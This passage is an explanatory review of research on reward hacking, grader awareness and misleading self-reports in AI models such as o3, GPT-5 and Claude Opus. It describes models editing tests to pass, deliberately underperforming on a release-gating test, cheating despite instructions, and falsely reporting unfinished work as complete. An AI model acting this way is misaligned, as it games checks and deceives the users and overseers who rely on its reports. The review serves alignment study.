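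The team also needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked. A gap of zero in a new model could therefore mean either that graders don't influence the model or that it didn't learn what the documents said. The method later gave sensible results on Redwood's models, which the team had not trained, and this eases the concern somewhat.

The tests are also narrow, since nearly all of them involve short programming tasks, where developers do a great deal of reinforcement learning and unit tests are a constant reminder of grading. A model that follows graders when it writes code could still follow users when it gives advice. Researchers could run the same experiment on advice, which would be much closer to the restaurant owner's case. For instance, they could use documents in which graders reward confident plans and users prefer to hear about the risks.

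### What this implies for released models

The version of o3 that people use has been through safety training, and a study on OpenAI's research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, gives a mixed picture of what that training changes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models' reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario they have been given. They call this metagaming, after the term for tabletop game players who act on knowledge their characters don't have. Metagaming differs from reward-seeking because a model can think about its grader without trying to satisfy it.

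Metagaming became more common during the same reinforcement learning, in tests of both ability and alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also rose on a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

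Schoen and Nitishinskaya then compared the late checkpoint with the released o3. On an impossible coding task, the share of runs with metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test in which a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the test about falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

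Two explanations fit the last result, which looks like a great success for safety training. The released model may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or it may have learned that graders reward honesty in situations like this and stopped writing about graders. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these apart.

A simpler experiment, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, gave models an instruction and a hint that a different answer would earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It even decoded the hint from an obscure programming language to follow it, and sometimes followed it even after a warning that people would review its reasoning. In the discussion, one commenter thought the released model had mostly stopped for the right reasons, because OpenAI probably hadn't trained it on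 traps like this one. Another replied that the released model's reasoning was full of speculation about being tested, so it might only have become better at spotting traps.

Written metagaming is rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with its coding agent, Codex, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates are encouraging, but they cover only what models write down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, with no mention of grading in the prompt or the model's reasoning.

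Two released models, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, had average grader gaps for comprehensions of 33 points and 2 points, respectively, so a released model can lean noticeably towards graders, but not all do. Outside researchers can't repeat the o3 experiment because OpenAI hasn't released those checkpoints, but Apollo has published the documents, and anyone can try them on open models.

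The follow-up post discusses a further difficulty with running the test on a model that has had safety training. Suppose the released o3 were fine-tuned on the documents and then broke its promises whenever it believed that graders rewarded completion. That might reveal a motive that safety training had only hidden, but it might also happen because fine-tuning can undo safety training, whatever the documents are about. The post suggests adding the documents at the end of pretraining and then repeating all the later stages, including safety training. This would give a much clearer answer but would cost far more than fine-tuning a finished model.

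## When trained habits override explicit instructions

Most users mainly need to know whether a model will do as they ask, including when its training has favoured something else. An override occurs when a model could follow a clear instruction but acts on a tendency from training instead.

Suppose you ask a model for advice in plain paragraphs with no lists, and it answers with a list. It may have misunderstood you, perhaps taking "lists" to mean only numbered ones. It may have been unable to comply, which is unlikely here but common with requests for an exact number of words. It may also have refused, though refusals are usually explicit. If you can rule out all three, a habit has probably overridden your instruction. Researchers can check for misunderstanding by rewording the request, and for inability by finding conditions in which the same model complies. To show that the habit came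 from training, they need to compare the model with an earlier version.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, consists of 1,012 requests that go against what models usually see in fine-tuning, such as writing code without comments or giving deliberately wrong answers. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 came first with 75.7 out of 100, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 30.4. On the requests for wrong answers, o3-mini scored 93.9 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0. DeepSeek-V3.1 can surely write a wrong answer, but its score doesn't distinguish a habit of answering correctly from a reluctance to state falsehoods. Reasoning seems to help with unusual requests, since the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 and the non-reasoning version scored 40.3.

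### Requests not to cheat

The best-known overrides involve reward hacking. In June 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of how often o3 cheated under different prompts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| What METR added to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
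|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to solve the task only in ways its designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because the script would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The Alzheimer's prompt refers to a script that speeds up the training of AI models, which matches a task in RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. All the percentages are multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 runs per prompt. If so, 80% and 70% differ by only two runs, and 80% and 95% by three. The table is therefore weak evidence that asking for intended methods made o3 cheat more, but much stronger evidence that none of these requests came close to stopping it.

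A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, used a RE-Bench task on which METR had seen very high rates of cheating. The model had to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible while producing almost the same trained network. Its score depended only on running time, as long as the network's weights were close enough to those of a reference model. The model could score well by skipping the training and getting the right weights some other way. GPT-5, acting as judge, found that o3 had cheated in all 10 runs.

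o3 may have misunderstood the task in these 10 runs, because it was allowed to modify anything in its working folder. The experimenter therefore added a sentence saying that o3 had to train its own model and couldn't just copy the reference model, but this made no difference. A warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the cheating to 3 runs out of 10. If the warning had no effect, a difference this large would occur only about three times in a thousand. In the other seven runs, o3 tried plausible ways of speeding up the training, so it could approach the task as intended.

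The warning mentions the score but adds nothing to the description of what the user wants. Its success is consistent with Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 became more sensitive to graders during training. Alternatively, o3 may have taken the warning as a sign that the user really meant the rule. The experiment used one task, one judge and ten runs per prompt, so it can't separate these explanations. The experimenter also called the fix brittle.

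In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted violations without relying on a judge. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might imply that a function should return 2 for some input, while a test requires 3. They told the models to follow the description when the two conflicted, so a model could pass the tests only by breaking its instructions.

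On short, single-file puzzles, the wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated. The strictest prompt told models to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not to shape the code to pass them. GPT-5 cheated on 1% of these puzzles with that prompt and on as many as 92% with a looser one. For o3, the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. Performance on the original, solvable puzzles did not change significantly.

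Much of GPT-5's 92% probably didn't come from overriding instructions. The looser prompts didn't specify what to do if the tests and the description disagreed, and one included an instruction to satisfy both. GPT-5 therefore had to choose between them, and it nearly always favoured the tests. This matters for hard-to-measure goals because instructions about them usually leave a lot unspecified. For example, a request for "a plan that will keep the restaurant open" doesn't specify what to do when the most convincing plan is not the most reliable one.

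The strict prompt reduced cheating much less on larger tasks taken from real software projects. GPT-5's cheating rate fell only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The instruction was about as clear as it had been on the puzzles, where GPT-5 had shown that it could comply.

Some of this cheating may have come from the experiment's design. Models had to keep going for a fixed number of turns and received feedback each time a submission failed, so stopping to explain the problem didn't end the task. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by flagging the problem for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. These two models mostly followed the instructions once they had an accepted way to do so. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. When Claude models cheated on these tasks, more than 79% of the time they did so by editing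 the tests, a clear override of the prompt, which forbade this in capital letters.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) extended the evidence beyond programming. Five of its eight settings involve no code. In one, a customer-service model is instructed to end every conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. The score is how much more often the model leaves out the link with belligerent customers than with friendly ones. A model that left it out of 30% of belligerent conversations and 10% of friendly ones would score 20 points. In another setting, a sales model is short of its quarterly quota and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale.

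Every leading model tested gamed at least some of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest.

To test whether training is responsible, they also compared four pairs of open models, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%, so a model that started at 10% would end up between about 13% and 27%. The average rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Some of this increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier versions often didn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat.

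Forbidding the specific exploit reduced its use by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already used it rarely. The instruction nearly eliminated invalid sales but made only a modest difference in coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because users would have to know in advance which exploits to forbid.

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. Secure AI Now's advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites the report's finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. Rogero cites the same report as showing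 that some agents ignored instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The behaviour it describes looks like an excessive drive to finish the current task, as one would expect if training had rewarded finishing.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where models must find a hidden string while staying within set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes runs in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. It also explains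 that not every attempt overrode the instructions, and some models may have thought the rules allowed what they did. When asked afterwards, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary work. Rogero describes a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

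### Habits unrelated to cheating

Training can also leave a model with habits that help nobody. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin", to its source. Mentions of the word rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which prompted the model to be playful and enthusiastic about science. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

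The reward used to train the Nerdy personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, scoring them higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Graders applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt during training. OpenAI then used some of the models' own outputs as fine-tuning examples, which probably spread the habit further.

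A reward attached to one instruction changed how the models responded to others, which is a clear case of something the formula for J(π) does not rule out. At first this habit didn't override any instruction, because nobody had told the models to avoid goblins.

OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. So the company added a rule to the standing instructions of Codex, its coding agent. Willison (2026) quotes the rule, which forbids mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. OpenAI gave no figures for how well the rule worked.

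People can only write an instruction against a habit they have noticed. A model's habit of mentioning goblins is easy to spot, but a user may not realise that a model flatters them out of habit, as OpenAI's GPT-4o became known for doing in 2025.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) report a comparison that comes close to a controlled experiment on this kind of override. They fine-tuned open models to write their reasoning in Greek so that Greek-speaking users could follow it. Before this training, a Qwen model told to reason in English about Greek questions did so every time. A version trained only on Greek reasoning followed that instruction in 0 of 1,000 cases.

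The model apparently learned to ignore requests for a different language because, in its training, such requests had never changed the right answer. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation, since the request was simple and the researchers found no prompt that changed the result. Inability is also a poor explanation, since the same fine-tuned model reasoned in English 99.3% of the time when the question was in English. The habit did not come from gaming a score either, because the training consisted of examples to imitate.

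Kirouane and Petrocheilos then retrained the models on Greek and English examples in which the reasoning was in the same language as the question. They gave the models the same 1,000 Greek questions and told them to reason in English. The Qwen model now complied 44.8% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 62.5%, but two of Nvidia's Nemotron models still never did. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance then raised the Qwen model's rate to 53.9%.

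The four models had gone through the same retraining, so their different results must partly reflect what each developer had done before it. The instruction worked far better in the other direction, where all four models answered English questions in Greek at least 83.7% of the time. Someone who tested only that direction would have concluded that the models followed language instructions quite well.

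### Differences between models

Overrides are far more common in some models than in others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Rates also vary within a company, as Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

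Some of the cheating that Gray Swan counts does not break an explicit instruction. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model can also get a low cheating rate by recognising that it is being tested. Even so, the difference between rates of 0.8% and 62.8% is hard to explain unless developers have much control over this behaviour.

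The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. They may find more ways to cheat, but they may also need to cheat less often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared models' scores on standard programming tests with their scores under stricter conditions. On one set of tests, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91% to 82% under the stricter conditions. Newer models generally showed more reward hacking than older ones, except OpenAI's GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating in more capable models, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. A study of long coding tasks included in Rogero's review found less reward hacking in more capable models.

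AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supports this, with cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. But as Rogero notes, Thaman also found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder ones. A low rate is therefore reassuring only for tasks about as hard as those tested.

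A capable model can also cheat so often that it is hard to assess. METR estimates how long tasks can get, in human working time, before a model fails half of them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and roughly ten times as long if it counted as success.

### Permission to cheat during training

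Developers who can't remove every loophole from their training tasks can still try to change what a model learns from using one. Suppose a training prompt asks for an honest solution, but the model cheats and gets full marks. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat even when told not to. Damani and colleagues' program-repair model learned in much the same way to rewrite programs from scratch even when instructed not to.

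With inoculation prompting, developers change the instruction instead, telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is fine on this task. The model may cheat just as often and earn the same reward, but its instructions now permit this. Training therefore doesn't teach it to ignore instructions, and it is more likely to provide an honest solution when a user later asks for one.

In Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Rogero reports that Anthropic found inoculation prompting more successful than ordinary corrective training. Researchers don't have a good explanation of why it works, and researchers later found gaps in its protection. Anthropic recommends combining it with other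 defences.

The method might also help with hard-to-measure goals. In the earlier example, human raters misjudged 20 of 1,000 tasks and so rewarded answers that only looked good. Developers could tell the model during training to write whatever the rater will like best, without having to identify those 20 tasks. The model would then be following instructions when it answered them, so training would no longer push it to put the rater's preferences ahead of its instructions. But it would still get no practice at giving advice that works when weaker advice would have pleased the rater more, and it might do this poorly even if it tried.

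### Whether developers can train overrides away

The overrides refute the strong version of the decoupling claim, that the prompt alone determines what a model pursues. Many also tend in the direction Christiano predicted. The models that cheated on impossible tasks broke rules to pass tests, which is what graders of code usually reward, whereas the coding agents that Saebo and colleagues studied broke rules in favour of security.

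The weak version of the claim still holds, since even models with strong habits do different things for different users. The evidence also gives some reason to think overrides are a defect that developers can reduce. GPT-5 followed the strict prompt on nearly every puzzle, and most of its cheating on larger projects stopped when it had a way to report the problem. Some current models rarely cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios.

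These improvements depended on being able to detect the failure. In the impossible tasks, every pass was a violation. OpenAI could count goblins, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos could count Greek letters. If a model ignored a restaurant owner's request for a plan that works and wrote one that merely sounds good, there would be nothing comparable to count. Developers would have to reduce the overrides they can detect and hope the improvement carries over to the rest.

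A tendency to respect instructions might well carry over from one kind of work to another. The reasoning training that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied was mostly mathematics and code, but it also made models exploit their graders more often in settings such as customer service. However, identical retraining restored some obedience about language in two of the Greek-reasoning models and none in the other two.

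Researchers could test this by training a model not to cheat, using only coding tasks, and then checking whether it still withholds the rating link from angry customers. Customer service is much more like giving advice than programming is, and researchers can easily count how often the model sends the link.

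## Whether hard-to-measure goals are pursued as well as measurable ones

A model can follow every rule in its prompt and still do poorer work when the result is hard to check. It might repair a program well but write a weak business plan, without cheating at either. Christiano's argument predicts such a difference, while the strong version of the decoupling claim predicts none beyond what the difficulty of the work explains. Comparing a model's scores on the two kinds of work can't show which view is right, because a good business plan may be harder to produce than a repair.

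### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs pairs of tasks that are about equally difficult, where only one can be checked quickly. For example, one task could be to repair a fault in a software library (code that other programs use), since the library's test suite can confirm the repair within seconds. The other could be to write a guide that helps programmers move from the old version of the library to the new one, since the quality of a guide is hard to check automatically. If experienced programmers need about two hours for each task, the pair is reasonably well matched.

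Experts then judge both results, which would be too expensive for developers to do for every answer in training. The library's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, review the repair line by line. Ten programmers who have never used the library follow the guide, and the researchers count how many succeed. Professionals do the same tasks for comparison, and the judges don't know whether a model or a professional produced each result. Suppose the results over many pairs look like this.

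| | Repairs that maintainers accept | Readers who succeed with the guide | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Model | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

The professionals also do worse on the guides, so only 20 points of the model's drop need an explanation specific to the model.

Those 20 points could come from a lack of skill, a lack of effort, or apparent-success-seeking, which is a tendency to make work look successful even if that makes it less successful. Ryan Greenblatt used this term in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*.

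Suppose a guide fails because its sixth step doesn't work on a new computer. If the researchers point this out and the model still can't correct the step, it probably lacks the skill. If it corrects the step easily, and its log shows it never tried out the guide, it could have done better with more effort. The researchers can then check how the model described its work. If it reported leaving the last four steps untested, it made too little effort but was honest about it. If it described the guide as fully tested, it also made its work look better than it was.

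The researchers could also tell some copies of the model that programmers will follow the guide the next day, and others that a manager will skim it. If the model adjusts its effort to what a reader will notice, it should write better guides for the programmers.

Promising a reward in the prompt is probably a poor way to find out whether a model is holding back effort. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, and wording about incentives had no effect on the results. Urging models on helped somewhat in Everitt and colleagues' tower-building experiment, but a more direct test would be to make the model carry out every step of its own guide and see how much the guide improves.

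### Code that passes its tests

Two METR studies meet part of this standard. Both compare a quick check with a labor-intensive review of the same work, instead of comparing two kinds of task.

The first, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the programmers' tests. Its code passed all the tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches (proposed code changes) and judged that none was ready to use. They roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each patch, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests.

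The table shows how many of the patches had each kind of problem.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in code quality | 64% | 50% |

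Patches that passed were much more likely to have a sound main function, but they had the other problems about as often as patches that failed. Four patches is a very small sample, though. If half of all passing patches were ready to use, four would still include none about one time in 16. The reviewers also knew they were reading a model's work.

The figures on formatting do not fit a simple version of Christiano's argument well. Formatting is easy to measure, since a program can check it in seconds, yet the model neglected it about as often as documentation. The common feature of the neglected requirements may be that nobody scored them, even when scoring was possible. Developers could fix this for formatting by adding a check to the reward, but a good check for documentation would be much harder to write.

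METR used a basic agent with few tools, and the two projects had stricter standards than much other software. METR also saw the agent make decent progress towards the goals that the tests didn't cover. Performance on those goals might therefore be improving as fast as performance on the tests, but from a lower starting point.

METR ran a larger and better-controlled study in March 2026. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches were for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores patches by running tests, and 265 of the patches had passed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

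The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the models' test-passing patches were unfit to merge into the project. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

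The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. Given sampling error, the true acceptance rate for such human work could be from about 55% to 81%. By a rough calculation, the adjusted gap would then be between 18 and 30 points, which is still large.

Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions. But the maintainers rejected some patches for breaking other code, and others for not fixing the original problem, even though they had passed tests written to confirm the fix. METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

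It is less clear whether the gap grows as models improve. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, adjusted acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. METR considers this evidence weak.

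Claude Opus 4 produced hardly more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, so progress on tests doesn't bring the same progress on quality for every developer's models.

METR doesn't claim that these models were incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems. Each model had one attempt, while the human patches in the study had already been through review and revision, so the comparison is harder on the models. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, on old problems whose accepted solutions they may have recognised. In the models' favour, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

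A gap like this can arise without any bias towards measurable goals. Maintainers accept a patch only if it fixes the problem and meets several other requirements. Suppose a model meets each of four requirements 80% of the time, and its failures are independent. It would score 80% on a test of one requirement but meet all four only 41% of the time, even though it pursued them all equally well. Comparing the model with people corrects for some of this effect, because human patches have to meet the same requirements. The comparison would correct for more of it if the human patches had also been first attempts.

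Experts have found a smaller gap when they ask a narrower question. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair security flaws, two judges rated every patch, and a security expert settled the cases where the judges strongly disagreed. The expert judged 8 of the 100 test-passing patches to be incomplete. This is a minimum, because the expert didn't review patches on which the judges broadly agreed. Still, it suggests that tests can measure success fairly well when the goal is as definite as closing a security hole.

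Newer models still have trouble producing work that a maintainer would accept. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers defined what they would merge, spending over 40 hours on each task. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. Some of the failed patches presumably didn't work at all, so the low score doesn't measure the gap between passing tests and passing review.

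### Work that looks finished

METR's results don't show whether the models could tell that their patches fell short. Greenblatt's evidence bears more directly on this, though it comes from his own experience rather than an experiment. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long projects that they carried out unsupervised. By his account, they oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

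In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other things while it waits, and to make it possible to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a clear plan, then added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add any way to interrupt the program, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

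When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had actually done the conversion, it answered that it had not. He found that models would usually say straight away that they hadn't completed all their instructions if he asked. In another project, a model built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. The model presented some examples neatly and without comment when asked to show them, but immediately pointed out the flaw when asked if it noticed any issues.

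These answers suggest that the models could recognise the gap between the request and the result, so they had probably understood what he wanted. They don't show that a model was aware of the gap when it wrote its first report. The question may have prompted it to re-examine the work or to guess that something was wrong. Greenblatt mentions once asking a model to look for issues, and it kept asking which one he was hinting at, though there was none. A proper test would ask the same question of models that really had finished and count how often they said no.

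He also gathered informal evidence on skill and effort. He instructed Opus 4.5 to be thorough and to resist its tendency to stop early, but it often didn't follow these instructions. He then gave it a checklist and blocked it from stopping until it wrote a sentence confirming that it had gone through every item. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when it hadn't. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model cited time limits that didn't exist. He mostly solved the problem with enough of these measures, including a second AI that assigned any missing work as a new task, but the work became slower and more bloated. The model could therefore do much more of each task than it had at first.

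Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. The parts that models skipped tended to be difficult ones where a failure would show and a program couldn't easily confirm success. If a grader penalises visible failures but overlooks missing parts, a model scores higher by leaving out a difficult part and not mentioning it. Suppose each section of a report is worth one point, and an attempt at the hardest section would fail half the time and lose two points when it did. Trying it would score 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 points on average. Leaving it out would score 1 point if the grader overlooked the omission and 0 if the grader noticed. Skipping the section would therefore score higher than trying it in either case, and concealing the omission would score highest.

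Some of the early stopping is explained by the limited size of the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its window ran out, and training may have penalised long answers or cut off runs that exceeded the limit. Opus 4.6 had a window five times as large and much less often left tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to the extra room. But a length limit gives a model no reason to hide what it left out, so it doesn't explain the misleading reports.

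He distinguishes apparent-success-seeking from a separate weakness on conceptual and written work, which programs can't help grade. He found that models barely seemed to try on this work, and he suspects the causes are partly different. This observation is the most relevant to requests like the restaurant owner's, but he gives fewer details about it than about code and experiments.

Greenblatt describes the behaviour as a jumble of learned habits that did well in training, combined with something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models were following a deliberate plan to deceive. The reply *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* goes further, arguing that the behaviour looks like a reflex, not the pursuit of a reward. Some users may be pleased by an inflated report, but Greenblatt made it very clear that he was not. A model trying to please him would have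 adapted, but these models continued to inflate their reports.

This counts strongly against the idea that the models were working out what their current user would rate highly, but less strongly against the idea that training on flawed scores produced the habit. A habit can outlast the conditions that rewarded it, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. For a user with a hard-to-measure goal, the result is much the same under either explanation. The distinction matters more to developers, who could probably remove a habit by training against it, whereas a model that was working out what its graders would rate highly might only learn to hide the behaviour better.

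*why do models task game*, an August 2026 study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, offers some evidence that such behaviour is general. In one of its environments, a model had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds, as measured by a script. Rates of gaming tasks like this one correlated with rates of overconfidence in short conversations, such as when someone asked about a command-line tool that didn't exist. The correlation may reflect a general tendency to bluff, which would fit Greenblatt's account. It may also reflect developers' priorities, since a company that tolerates one fault in its models might tolerate the other.

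Greenblatt's account is limited to one expert's work with two models from one company. He didn't count the failures, or how often the same models succeeded on comparable tasks that were easy to check. He was deliberately pushing the models close to the limits of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see these problems much less. In many cases he couldn't tell bad motives from a lack of ability. He had also heard that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks.

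He expected the problems he had described to improve quickly. On tasks as demanding for future models as his were for the models he tested, he gave about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree and judging an answer may be nearly as difficult as producing it. Commercial pressure does the least to fix the behaviour on those tasks, because customers complain about the problems they notice.

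Later work suggests that the problem outlasted the models he used. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) still described coding agents that leave out required behaviour and write confident summaries that obscure the omission. The paper examined 411 records of agents' work and found that larger AI reviewers were not consistently better at judging it. When reviewers of GPT-5.4's patches received well-organised but unverified evidence, they caught more faulty patches but also rejected more sound ones. Reviewers could do well when they had the results of decisive tests, but hard-to-measure tasks lack such tests.

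### Professional work outside software

Developers can score software more easily than most kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields that are harder to score, such as architecture, animation and audio. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, takes a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement.

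When the index began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Progress has been fast, and stronger models have come out since, but on most projects the agents tested fell short of what a client would accept.

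One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their output and seldom looked at it critically. These findings support Greenblatt's impression with different tasks and newer models, including one from another company.

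The researchers also built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. They adjusted the judge until it gave the same overall success rate as the human evaluators for four earlier models, then applied it to two newer ones.

| Models | Success rate according to people | Success rate according to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
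| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge rated the newer models as succeeding about six times as often as the earlier ones, but people rated them as succeeding only about two to two and a half times as often. This gap could arise if models were improving faster at looking successful than at succeeding, as Greenblatt suspected. A simpler explanation is that the judge may have been too lenient towards middling work, because its single threshold was set on work that was nearly all bad. It also had trouble operating professional software, so it could miss faults that a client would find on opening the files.

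Either way, a developer who used a judge like this as a grader would reward a lot of work that clients would reject. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its scores were of some use.

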